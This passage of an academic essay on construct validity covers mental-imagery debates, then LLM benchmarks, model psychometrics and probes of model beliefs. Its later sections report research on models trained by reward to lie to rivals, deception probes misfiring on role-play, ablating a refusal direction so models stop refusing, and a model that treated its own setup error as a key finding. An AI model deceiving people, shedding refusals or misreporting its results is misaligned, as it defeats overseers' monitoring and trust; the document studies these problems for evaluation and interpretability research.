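- f gives each representation in the first theory its own counterpart in the second, so that no distinction is lost.
- Some definite procedure, written f⁻¹, translates the counterparts back.
- The second theory encodes each stimulus as the counterpart of what the first theory encodes, so E*(S) = f(E(S)).

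We can then define the second theory's other processes by translating back, doing what the first theory does, and translating the result forward again:

T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

Suppose the first theory encodes a stimulus as I and the second encodes it as f(I). When the first theory changes I into T(I), the second changes f(I) into f(T(I)). After any number of such steps, the second theory's representation is still f applied to the first's, and at the end D* gives the same response as D.

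To match response times as well, Anderson had to assume that each step in the second theory takes as long as the corresponding step in the first. If the second theory's steps actually involve translating back and forth, each must complete three operations in the time the first theory's step takes for one. He thought this acceptable because nobody knew how fast the brain could carry out any of these operations. He also expected that one could usually find a simpler process with the same result.

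His example was an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the person encodes the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional theory, the person has a list of statements about the letter, including that one point lies at 90 degrees and another at 63. The person can turn the letter by changing these angles to 91 and 64, then to 92 and 65, and so on, without converting the list into a grid. If each step takes 17 milliseconds, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes about two seconds to turn in either theory.

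The grid and the list mimic each other more closely than the serial and parallel models do. The philosopher Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, explains a common distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and corresponding states occur in the same order. The two models of checking letters are only weakly equivalent. While both letters are unfinished, the serial checker may be in either of two states, working on A or on B, and the parallel checker is in a single state, working on both. But if we count each one-degree turn as one step, the grid and the list are strongly equivalent.

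A network of laws that specified only which state follows which would therefore define "the orientation of the imagined letter" without settling whether people use a grid or a list. Newman had shown that specifying structure alone gives little information if we may choose any relation we like, and the same problem arises here because we may choose any process. To exclude the list, a theorist has to add a claim about the representation itself, such as that each part of it stands for a part of the letter and that distances between its parts correspond to distances in the letter.

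Anderson still thought theories of imagery could be tested. If response times had not risen with the angle, the grid theory and its mimic would both have been wrong. He thought psychologists should try to build one theory that predicts a wide range of results and worry less about its equivalents. No theory of imagery at the time came close to doing this.

### What the mimic costs

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn disagreed, although he too rejected mental pictures. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) imagines two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. In one, the theorist merely calculates the times from an equation, while in the other the times correspond to the number of operations the person performs. He thinks any psychologist would prefer the second theory, although behaviour does not distinguish them.

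This is a problem for the list theory of rotation. Adding 120 to an angle is no more work than adding 1, so a theorist seems to have no reason to say that people add one degree at a time, except to fit the data. Anderson had already argued that assuming slow changes in a number is no more arbitrary than assuming slow turning of a picture. He seems right about the grid, since a computer can calculate how a grid will look after a 120-degree turn without going through the positions in between. Pylyshyn's standard therefore counts against both theories until someone explains why the steps have to be small.

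According to the encyclopedia article *Imagery, Mental*, Pylyshyn objected to the view that mental images are like pictures, arguing that imagery cannot work like perception because background knowledge and beliefs influence it. For example, if people turned an imagined object more slowly after hearing that it was made of lead, their response times would reflect what they know about heavy objects and would reveal little about the format of their mental images.

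Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accused Anderson of five fallacies, including the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. Hayes-Roth argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. This might happen with a coarse grid, where two lines with slightly different slopes can fill exactly the same squares, although a list could record both slopes. The grid theory then cannot mimic a list theory in which people use the difference. The list theory can still mimic the grid theory, but only if people discard details from the list exactly where a grid would lose them. Anderson's proof is still valid because he had stated the condition that no distinction may be lost, but it covers fewer pairs of theories than one might think.

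Anderson agreed that a process proposed to mimic another can become too inefficient to be believable. Lynn Cooper's experiments seemed to indicate that complexity doesn't slow people down when they match shapes, but does when they match verbal material. If the mind stored both in one format, people would have to be matching words more slowly than they could, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient". He thought arguments of this kind might establish that there are two or more formats, but not what the formats are like.

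Buller doubts that efficiency is a good guide, because the brain may not be efficient. He cites Sternberg's finding that people go on scanning a list of digits after they have found a match. This is weak evidence, since it assumes that people scan one digit at a time, which is disputed. His main argument, which is more persuasive, is that evidence such as response times can favour one theory over another only if each kind of state in the theory regularly corresponds to a kind of brain state. If the brain carried out the same mental step in a different way each time, the step might take 10 milliseconds on one occasion and 50 on another, and we could not predict response times by counting steps. He concludes that psychologists have to study mental procedures and the brain together.

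### Looking at and disrupting the brain

Anderson allowed that direct observation of the brain could settle the matter. If someone found a grid of data on the brain's surface that corresponded to a picture, he thought it would be unreasonable to go on doubting. But the evidence available in 1978 was much less direct. Psychologists knew, for instance, that damage to the right half of the brain tends to impair performance on spatial tasks, but Anderson pointed out that the right half might store descriptions of what people see, or the procedures for using them.

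Later researchers studied the early visual cortex, the first part of the brain's surface to receive signals from the eyes. It is laid out like a map, with neighbouring points in a person's field of view mostly activating neighbouring cells. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports an experiment in which Kosslyn and colleagues stimulated this area with magnetic pulses sent through the skull, which briefly disrupt the cells underneath. The stimulation affected people's visual imagery. *Visual imagination can influence visual perception* notes that disrupting the visual cortex in this way affects both seeing and imagining.

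If disrupting the visual cortex makes people worse at imagining, the area probably contributes to imagery. This is stronger evidence than a brain scan, which might show activity that merely accompanies imagery, as the running of a computer's fan accompanies its calculations.

Someone who favours descriptions can still say that the pulses disrupted cells that store descriptions. But researchers learned about the map-like layout by studying how people see, and did not assume it to explain imagery. The defender of descriptions therefore has to explain why the brain would use a map to store abstract statements. Linking a theory to a part of the network that has its own evidence does not rule out a rival theory that predicts the same behaviour, but it gives the rival's defenders more to explain.

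Brain scans have added another kind of observable. Researchers can train a program to recognize what a person is looking at from their brain activity. According to *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, such programs can also identify what people are imagining, even when trained only on people who were looking. Looking and imagining must therefore involve some of the same brain activity. But some studies found the relevant patterns in the early visual cortex, and others found them in later areas, where the layout is less like a map of the scene. This may be because people need the early areas only when they imagine fine detail.

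### People without images

Some people say they cannot form visual images, a condition called aphantasia. If picture theories were right about everyone, these people should do badly on tasks such as mental rotation.

A patient known as MX suddenly lost the ability to imagine the faces of his wife and close friends. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a task in which MX and ten people of similar age and occupation compared pairs of objects at different angles. MX was as accurate as the others but took longer overall. Their response times rose with the angle in the usual way, except for a drop at 180 degrees, while his rose between 0 and 40 degrees and then stayed nearly flat until 160. He said that he compared the angles between the objects by eye.

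If the experimenters had recorded only accuracy, MX would have seemed to solve the problems the same way as everyone else. His response times showed a difference, and they are consistent with what he said. His case also suggests that people solve rotation problems in more than one way.

However, response times do not always reveal a difference in strategy. In *Uncovering the cognitive processes underlying mental rotation*, people followed instructions to mentally rotate objects using different strategies. Their response times rose with the angle of rotation, and neither speed nor accuracy differed detectably between strategies. The researchers also recorded eye movements, which might differ even when two strategies take equally long.

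People other than MX can also be accurate without imagery. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes a study by Liu and Bartolomeo in which people had to imagine pairs of things and judge, for example, whether a beaver or a fox is longer. People with aphantasia were as accurate as others but slower, except on questions about spatial layout. They may have used a strategy that involves no images, or they may have formed images without being aware of them.

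The second possibility depends on a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*. "Mental imagery" can mean a conscious experience that resembles seeing, or picture-like representations in the mind. People with aphantasia report that they lack the experience, but this does not imply that they lack the representations.

Other measures do not depend on what people say about their experience. When each eye sees a different picture, people usually see one picture at a time, and imagining one of them beforehand makes them more likely to see it first. *Imagine, and you will find* reports that imagining a picture had no such effect on people with aphantasia. Most people's pupils also shrink slightly when they imagine something bright, as they do in real light. *Missing images* reports that this response is weaker in people with aphantasia. These findings suggest that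 people with aphantasia lack something, and are not just describing ordinary imagery differently.

But *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* also covers work by Meng and colleagues, who found patterns related to imagery in the early visual cortex of people with aphantasia. The patterns contained less sensory information than usual, or contained it in an altered form. These people may be using weak images that they are not aware of. Or the patterns may have no effect on their answers, in which case similar patterns in other people are weaker evidence for mental pictures than they seemed. The review also reports Bartolomeo and colleagues' argument that imagery depends mainly on the left fusiform gyrus, an area further along the visual pathway, and that this area may activate the early visual cortex only as a side effect.

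Researchers could test this by disrupting the early visual cortex while people with aphantasia answer questions such as the one about the beaver and the fox. If the disruption led to more mistakes, the patterns would probably be contributing to the answers.

Even that would not settle whether the brain uses the patterns as pictures. Neighbouring cells on a map could still work like entries in a list, if the next step used each cell's activity and ignored its location. Anderson's argument therefore also applies to the step that uses the map. A defender of pictures would have to find a change that would affect this step only if it used the distances between cells. If no such change made any difference, it would be hard to say what the two sides still disagreed about, even though Pylyshyn is right that a well-defined claim can be true before anyone knows how to test it.

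## Applying networks to the test scores of AI models

Language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. People use them to answer questions, write programs and do other work. Researchers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

Suppose a model correctly continues 90 per cent of the number sequences in a benchmark. That result is enough for someone who only needs number sequences continued. But people often say that the model can reason, and then expect it to handle a legal case or a tax form too. This would be a fair guess about a person, because people who are good at such puzzles tend to be good at other problems that require reasoning. To make the same guess about a model, we need reason to think that these abilities go together in models as well.

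### A network before a benchmark

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should build a network around "reasoning" before they write questions to test it. He suggests borrowing one from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, checking a logical argument or planning several steps ahead. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, often called general intelligence, which accounts for the correlations between the broad abilities.

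The researcher then writes a benchmark for each task. The questions should cover the task fairly and should not have appeared in the models' training data. If two people independently write benchmarks for continuing sequences, models that do well on one should do well on the other. The researcher then takes a weighted average of the task scores as a score for reasoning and compares it with scores for other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, the reasoning score should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Someone who wants to use the reasoning score to choose a model for tax forms should also check that high scorers fill in tax forms well. Freiesleben cites a review by Bean and colleagues, *Measuring what matters* (2025), as evidence that many current benchmarks also measure abilities they are not meant to.

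Freiesleben prefers this approach to Borsboom's, on which a reasoning benchmark is valid only if reasoning exists in the model and causes its scores. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving as people do when they reason. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. A strict follower of Borsboom could refuse to speak of reasoning in models until researchers find broader mechanisms, but Freiesleben thinks this would deprive people of useful words for describing and predicting what models do. A more lenient follower could identify the ability with the behaviour itself. But doing well on one set of tasks doesn't cause a model to do well on another, so this would leave only correlations, which a network already describes.

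He complains that Messick and Kane, who ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score, give little help in defining reasoning. Kane himself thinks that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need support from a network of laws.

The complaint about Messick and Kane seems fair, but Freiesleben can't avoid claims about causes as easily as he suggests. If several models differ only in how many published logic and memory puzzles they have memorized, those that have memorized more will score higher on both kinds, so the scores for reasoning and working memory will correlate as the human theory predicts. Freiesleben excludes such cases by requiring that the models haven't seen the questions, but the reason for this requirement is that a memorized answer doesn't come from reasoning, which is a claim about what causes the score.

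Researchers who test AI models have a better answer than psychologists do to Borsboom's charge that psychologists' networks are too sketchy to pick out one attribute. They can easily give a model hundreds of tests, which few people would sit through. Networks for models could therefore become much richer than networks for people, if the models' scores follow any stable laws.

### Human abilities and the size of models

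*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities to 591 models from a public leaderboard. They assigned the leaderboard's tests to abilities in the theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the scores did not group acceptably in this way. Instead, they found one factor that affected every test and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and another that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

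So something like the top level of the human theory appeared in the models, but the divisions below it did not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat reasoning as a separate ability. As Kearns points out, if scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on a history quiz, we have no reason to posit a mathematical ability in addition to a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

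Even the general factor may have a different origin in models than in people. Among children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Models also differ in size (the number of adjustable values in the network), and larger models tend to do better at most things. Kearns examined this using the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the leaderboard on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or naming the shape that a piece of code draws. The average correlation between tasks was .64. It fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the model's size.

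A simple case shows how this works. If two tasks correlate .64 with each other, and each correlates .55 with size, the correlation that remains after we remove the effect of size is

(.64 − .55 × .55) / (1 − .55²) = .48

Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves a good deal unexplained. If larger models really reason better, removing the effect of size also removes real differences in reasoning.

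Kearns therefore keeps size in the network as an influence on abilities, which in turn influence scores. Each task also has its own source of error, such as an unusual answer format. This "structured capabilities model" relates abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve, because no AI model can score above 100 per cent and even a very weak one will get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

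In an ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. In the structured version, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns attributes the more even split to separating size from ability, but a version with the S-shaped curve and without size gave almost the same figures, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve is the more likely reason. Size also still accounts for between 38 and 55 per cent of the variance in each of the three factors.

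Kearns also made a riskier test by leaving out one task at a time and estimating abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the missing task to relate it to these abilities, then predicted the highest 20 per cent. The structured version did better than an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .64), and one task accounted for about 70 per cent of it. Predictions from size alone were much worse than either, with an average error of 3.56, so a model's results on other tasks evidently provide information about it that its size does not.

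These samples also differ from samples of people. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded most of them, largely because they were redundant, whereas Kearns kept nearly all the models with complete results. If a leaderboard contains twenty slightly altered copies of one model that is good at both sarcasm and shapes, scores on the two tasks will correlate more strongly, although the twenty copies provide hardly more information than one. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests. A correlation between abilities may therefore change when the next few hundred models appear.

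### Personality questionnaires for models

Researchers have also given models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Part of the anxiety network could be tested on models, which can't sweat but can fill in a questionnaire, repeat digits backwards and do arithmetic. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, objects that human anxiety presupposes a lasting self, an experience of time and a body that threats can harm, and that nobody has established these in current models. A model may therefore agree with "I worry about the future" without being anxious. A network theorist can leave open for the moment whether the model is anxious and ask whether its answers are related to anything else.

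The evidence so far is discouraging. Most of it concerns the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which vary fairly independently among people. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, compared five Big Five questionnaires, adapted the items to suit language models, and gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Only 3 per cent of the variance in scores came from differences between models. Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least .92 between them.

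Training may explain part of this. Zierahn and colleagues compared models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions, and found that it had moved the scores towards socially desirable traits. A model that has learned to give the most acceptable answer will appear agreeable, conscientious and calm at once. This resembles the halo effect in ratings of teachers, except that the model is rating itself. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found a similar lack of variety on a larger set of questionnaires. Across 50 models and 45 human questionnaires, a single dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models.

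A questionnaire can also produce consistent answers that predict almost nothing about behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) describes tests of 11 models that played assigned characters. Their answers to different questions about the same trait agreed about as well as people's do, with values between .79 and .86 on a standard measure of consistency. But the trait scores correlated about .06 or .07 with behaviour on related tasks, so they explained less than half of one per cent of the variance in that behaviour. Writing new questions for models may not solve this, since *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap between answers and behaviour even with a questionnaire designed for models.

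Sometimes a relation appears in one setting and is weak or absent in another. Lin describes a model whose personality scores were mostly only weakly related to how users perceived it while it helped them with a task. Yet the scores matched the personality profiles that researchers had assigned to the model, and correlated to varying degrees with people's ratings of the traits it showed in stories. The questionnaire may measure which character the model is playing. That character would also be a construct, but it would follow different laws from a human trait, since a researcher can change it with a sentence.

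Other results reverse when someone changes a detail that should not matter. In one of Lin's examples, GPT models judging moral dilemmas seemed to prefer saving more lives, and saving humans over animals. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. We can't attribute a preference for saving more lives to a model based on answers that depend on the labels. Some tests are more stable. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave tests of sexism, racism and morality to 17 models and found moderate reliability when they varied the items and instructions.

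When the scores conflict with the network, Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This would be good advice if the network had a strong record. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and the Big Five have such a record with people, but it doesn't automatically carry over to AI models. A failed prediction counts little against a test if we had little reason to trust the network beforehand, as the earlier calculation about dividing blame showed.

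### Tied on an index, apart at work

Networks also matter for interpreting a single score of a model's overall ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a comparison of the index with models' performance on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch AI's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

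These percentages come from lists of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 65 per cent means the model met 65 per cent of the requirements, and the group would reject or revise such work from an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That paper describes an earlier round in October, which had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

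The right conclusion for a network theorist depends on how people use the index. If it only summarizes benchmark results, it is an intervening variable, like Hull's habit strength, and no evidence of how models perform at work could show that it is wrong. But many people will read it as a measure of a model's general capability. The index then stands for a construct, and the network presumably includes a law that more capable models do better work. Two models with the same index should then work about equally well, apart from measurement error.

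One gap of 17 points is only weak evidence against such a law. Suppose that the index correlates .9 with work scores across models, that work scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that both are roughly normally distributed. For pairs of models with the same index, the difference in work scores will have a standard deviation of

15 × √(1 − .9²) × √2 = 9.2 points

About one such pair in fifteen would differ by 17 points or more, or nearly one in five if the correlation were .8. So the index could be a good guide to work in general and still mislead someone choosing between these two models.

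The October round did not show a similar gap. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were close on the index, and both averaged 65 per cent on the work tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra but also averaged 65 per cent on the work tasks in November. This could mean that OpenAI's improvements helped more with benchmarks than with work, though the comparison is unreliable if the tasks or the grading changed between rounds.

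Models with similar totals can also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an overall index of 164, but on software engineering alone GPT-6 Astra trails by 164 to 167. Someone who chose a model for programming by the overall index alone would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

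The benchmarks in an index may agree partly because they share a method. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. At work, the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that checks only final answers to set questions gives a model little chance to make this kind of mistake.

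A network theorist should therefore treat the index as a summary of benchmark performance, and use it to predict how well models do at work only as far as researchers have measured that relation. She might add a second construct, such as judgement on open-ended tasks, to explain why Claude Fable 5.2 did better. But she would need to test it on new tasks, because she chose it to explain a gap she already knew about. Following Campbell and Fiske, she could measure two abilities, such as data analysis and research planning, each with both automatically graded questions and hand-graded work. If the automatic scores for the two abilities correlated strongly with each other but weakly with the hand-graded scores for the same abilities, the benchmarks would be measuring mainly how well models handle automatically graded questions.

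## Testing claims about the internal states of AI models

A benchmark score records which answers a model got right. We can't tell from the score whether a model that gave a wrong answer was mistaken or knew its answer was false. That depends on what the model believed, and belief is a construct. Researchers who study a model's beliefs can examine both its behaviour and what it computes between a question and its answer.

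### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and recalculates the numbers. The model then uses the last token's final list to calculate a probability for every possible next token. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations.

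To look for information about truth, a researcher can run the model on many sentences that are known to be true or false and record the activations. The researcher then trains a probe, a simple classifier that receives only the activations and not the sentence, to tell the two groups apart. The most common kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + b

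probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a model had only two activations, and training produced the weights 2 and −1, with b = 0. A sentence with activations 1.5 and 0.5 would score 2.5, so the probe would give it a 92 per cent probability of being true. A sentence with activations −0.5 and 1 would score −2 and get 12 per cent. Real probes work the same way with thousands of activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how researchers used probes to test whether the activations of a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello contain the state of each square.

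In an intervention, researchers deliberately change one condition and observe the effects. They can change the text a model reads or change its activations directly, for example by adding or removing a direction, which is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across many activations. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, praise an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues found a direction that seemed to control whether models refuse harmful requests. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, but scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

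Few psychologists have this kind of access. Researchers can also give a model the same problem repeatedly without it remembering earlier attempts, because every new conversation starts from the same state, as Herrmann and Levinstein note.

The claim "this pattern is the belief that Paris is in France" still goes beyond the readings. It implies something about what produces the pattern, and about what the model would do if the pattern were different or if someone gave it a reason to lie. The activations from a single run don't contain that information. Defining the belief operationally, as whatever the probe detects, would not help, because the probe's readings could then never be wrong.

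Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even if all it does is predict the next word. They say that critics who deny this confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things in the process. A model might similarly keep track of what is true because this helps it to predict text. The argument seems right, but it shows only that models could have beliefs, not that they do.

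### What a pattern must do to count as a belief

The least demanding view of representation is that an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, in the way that smoke carries information about fire. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that on this view your heart rate represents how excited you are. They distinguish states that only carry information from states that the system can use and states that it actually uses.

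To be usable, information must be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later stages can read. The signals leaving the eye, for example, contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them a good deal before a simple decoder could identify it. A successful linear probe therefore shows that information is present in an accessible form, but not that the system uses it. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, many parts of its nervous system carry information about the motion. Researchers interfered with one area of the visual cortex and found that the monkey's choices changed, which is how they learned that this area contributes to the decision.

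According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding set out three conditions in 2023 for activations to represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses this information to perform a task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. To illustrate the last condition, Baker and colleagues give the example of people who see a face in an electrical outlet. The brain area involved has made a mistake if its job is to help people recognize each other, but not if we say that it merely signals "a face or something like one".

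*Representation in large language models* rejects the condition about misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's success or failure by itself. It also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time. That objection matters for belief, because a state that affected only one task would hardly be a belief. Someone who believes that a shop is shut, for example, will act on this both when planning a walk and when answering a question about the shop.

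Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions specifically for belief, each of which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, what we decode should mostly be true.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, should survive rewording, and should extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
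- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work for different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the pattern in deciding what to output.

They argue that accuracy is not enough by itself. Researchers can test it only on settled facts, which also tend to be easy to check online and to match what most Westerners believe. A probe might have learned to detect either of those properties instead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

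We can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't believe both that it does and that it doesn't. However, coherence alone is not enough, because too many things are coherent. The events of a well-constructed novel are consistent with each other, and what most Westerners believe is mostly consistent too. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want all four conditions together.

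### A network for one belief

We can make these conditions more definite by writing a small network for a single belief. Suppose a model plans deliveries for a company. Five drivers have written that the bridge by the mill is open, but a later notice from the county states that it closed at noon. Let p be "the bridge is closed". Someone who thinks the model can believe p might assert these laws:

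- Good evidence for p strengthens the belief.
- The belief affects what the model says about p and also what it chooses to do.
- The belief combines with other beliefs to produce new ones.
- An instruction to lie about p changes the model's answer but not the belief.
- If someone changes the belief directly, everything that depends on it changes too.

A researcher trains a probe on other sentences and finds that it gives p a high score after the notice arrives. The probe may be detecting the model's belief, the answer the model is about to give, or what most people say. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

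| Test | Probe detects belief | Probe detects the coming answer | Probe detects what most people say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice arrives and someone asks about the bridge | Score for p rises | Score for p rises | Score for p stays low |
| The model learns that the bridge is the only way to the school | "Trucks can't reach the school" also scores high | It scores high only if the model is about to say it | It scores low, since nobody has said it |
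| A user tells the model to answer falsely | Score for p stays high | Score for p falls | Score for p stays low |
| A researcher gives the pattern the value it has when p is false | The model says "open" and sends trucks over the bridge | The model says "open" but still avoids the bridge | Nothing changes, because the pattern already has that value |

The notice alone can't distinguish a belief from the answer the model is about to give, because an honest model says what it believes, but the other tests can. A researcher could also combine the last two tests by changing the pattern while the model is trying to answer falsely. If the pattern is a belief, the model now believes the bridge is open, so its false answer should be "closed". If the pattern is only the answer the model is about to give, the model should say "open". Predicting "closed" is risky in Meehl's sense, because someone who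 rejected the belief hypothesis would have little reason to expect that answer.

As in psychology, each prediction depends on other assumptions. If the score doesn't rise, the model may have given more weight to the drivers than to the county. In the last test, a model that has just written "open" may base the route on that answer, so the researcher should ask for the route in a separate run.

Two different patterns might also pass every test. The theory would then lack a unique realization, and on Lewis's account "the belief that p" would name neither pattern. But researchers could try changing one pattern at a time to find out whether the two have the same effects.

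### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) examined what goes wrong when researchers train a probe only on honest answers. In the experiment, a model reads the value of a secret flag, which is 0 or 1. An ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell the ally the truth and give the rival the other value.

| Who asks | Flag | Answer the game prescribes |
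|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the flag and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a researcher who trains a probe on conversations with allies can't tell which of the two it has learned to detect. The researcher can find out only by applying the probe to conversations with rivals.

Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen case with the flag at 1 higher than a randomly chosen case with the flag at 0. A useless probe gets .5 and a perfect one gets 1. At the model's last layer, a probe trained on allies alone got .006 with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both allies and rivals got 1.000 on the same activations, so the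 information was still there, and the first probe had mostly followed the prescribed answer. Without the second probe, someone might conclude from the .006 that the model had learned to hide the truth.

The better probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of its advantage. It may also have been reading a copy of the flag's value, since the prompt stated it. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the value from a rule, such as that the flag is 1 if queue P has fewer items than queue Q. A probe could read a stated value by layer 4, but in this version it did no better than chance through layer 16 and was perfect by layer 24. This suggests that the later activations contain the result of a calculation. None of the models lied reliably in this version, so the test doesn't fully replicate the main result.

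Testing a probe on more honest answers would not have exposed the problem. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified new conversations with allies perfectly. On the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, one scored .080 and the other .986.

The better probe passes the test in which a model lies, but its direction had little effect on the model's answers. When Jayabahu added it to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a Gemma model that had merely been told to lie, the probe trained on allies had more influence. Depending on how strongly Jayabahu pushed the activations in its direction, the model told rivals the truth about a flag set to 1 between 16 and 93 per cent of the time, compared with 37 to 52 per cent for the better probe. We would expect the ally-trained probe's direction to control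 the answer better, despite being worse for reading the truth, if it represents the answer the model is about to give.

Even so, the model must use the flag's value somewhere, because it can't reliably output the opposite of a value it hasn't encoded. It may do this in an earlier layer or in a format that a single direction doesn't capture. Jayabahu also cautions that adding the same push on every trial may simply favour one answer, so these interventions are weak evidence about what the model uses.

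### Probes that mistake a performance for a lie

Other researchers have trained probes to detect deception itself. Gupta and colleagues tested two such probes, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had made in 2025 for Llama-3.3-70B. Gupta's team wrote prompts that lead the model to say something false without trying to fool anyone. In one, the user proposes a game of "Wrong Answers Only". In another, the model plays an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."

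Every response was honest in the relevant sense, so a good probe should have flagged almost none. Both probes flagged between 87 and 100 per cent of the responses that involved sarcasm, wrong answers given as a game, or reciting a line. They did better when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's deceptive words, flagging fewer than 36 per cent. One probe flagged 96 per cent of the responses in which a medieval peasant sincerely states what a peasant might believe, while the other flagged 4 per cent.

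Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role-play, false content or the topic of deception, and don't distinguish them from an intention to deceive. False content can't be the whole explanation, because translated and recited lies are equally false. Speaking in a character's voice may matter more. The results cover two probes on one model, and other probes may do better. Still, the results show why researchers need examples that contain everything that usually accompanies deception, but no deception.

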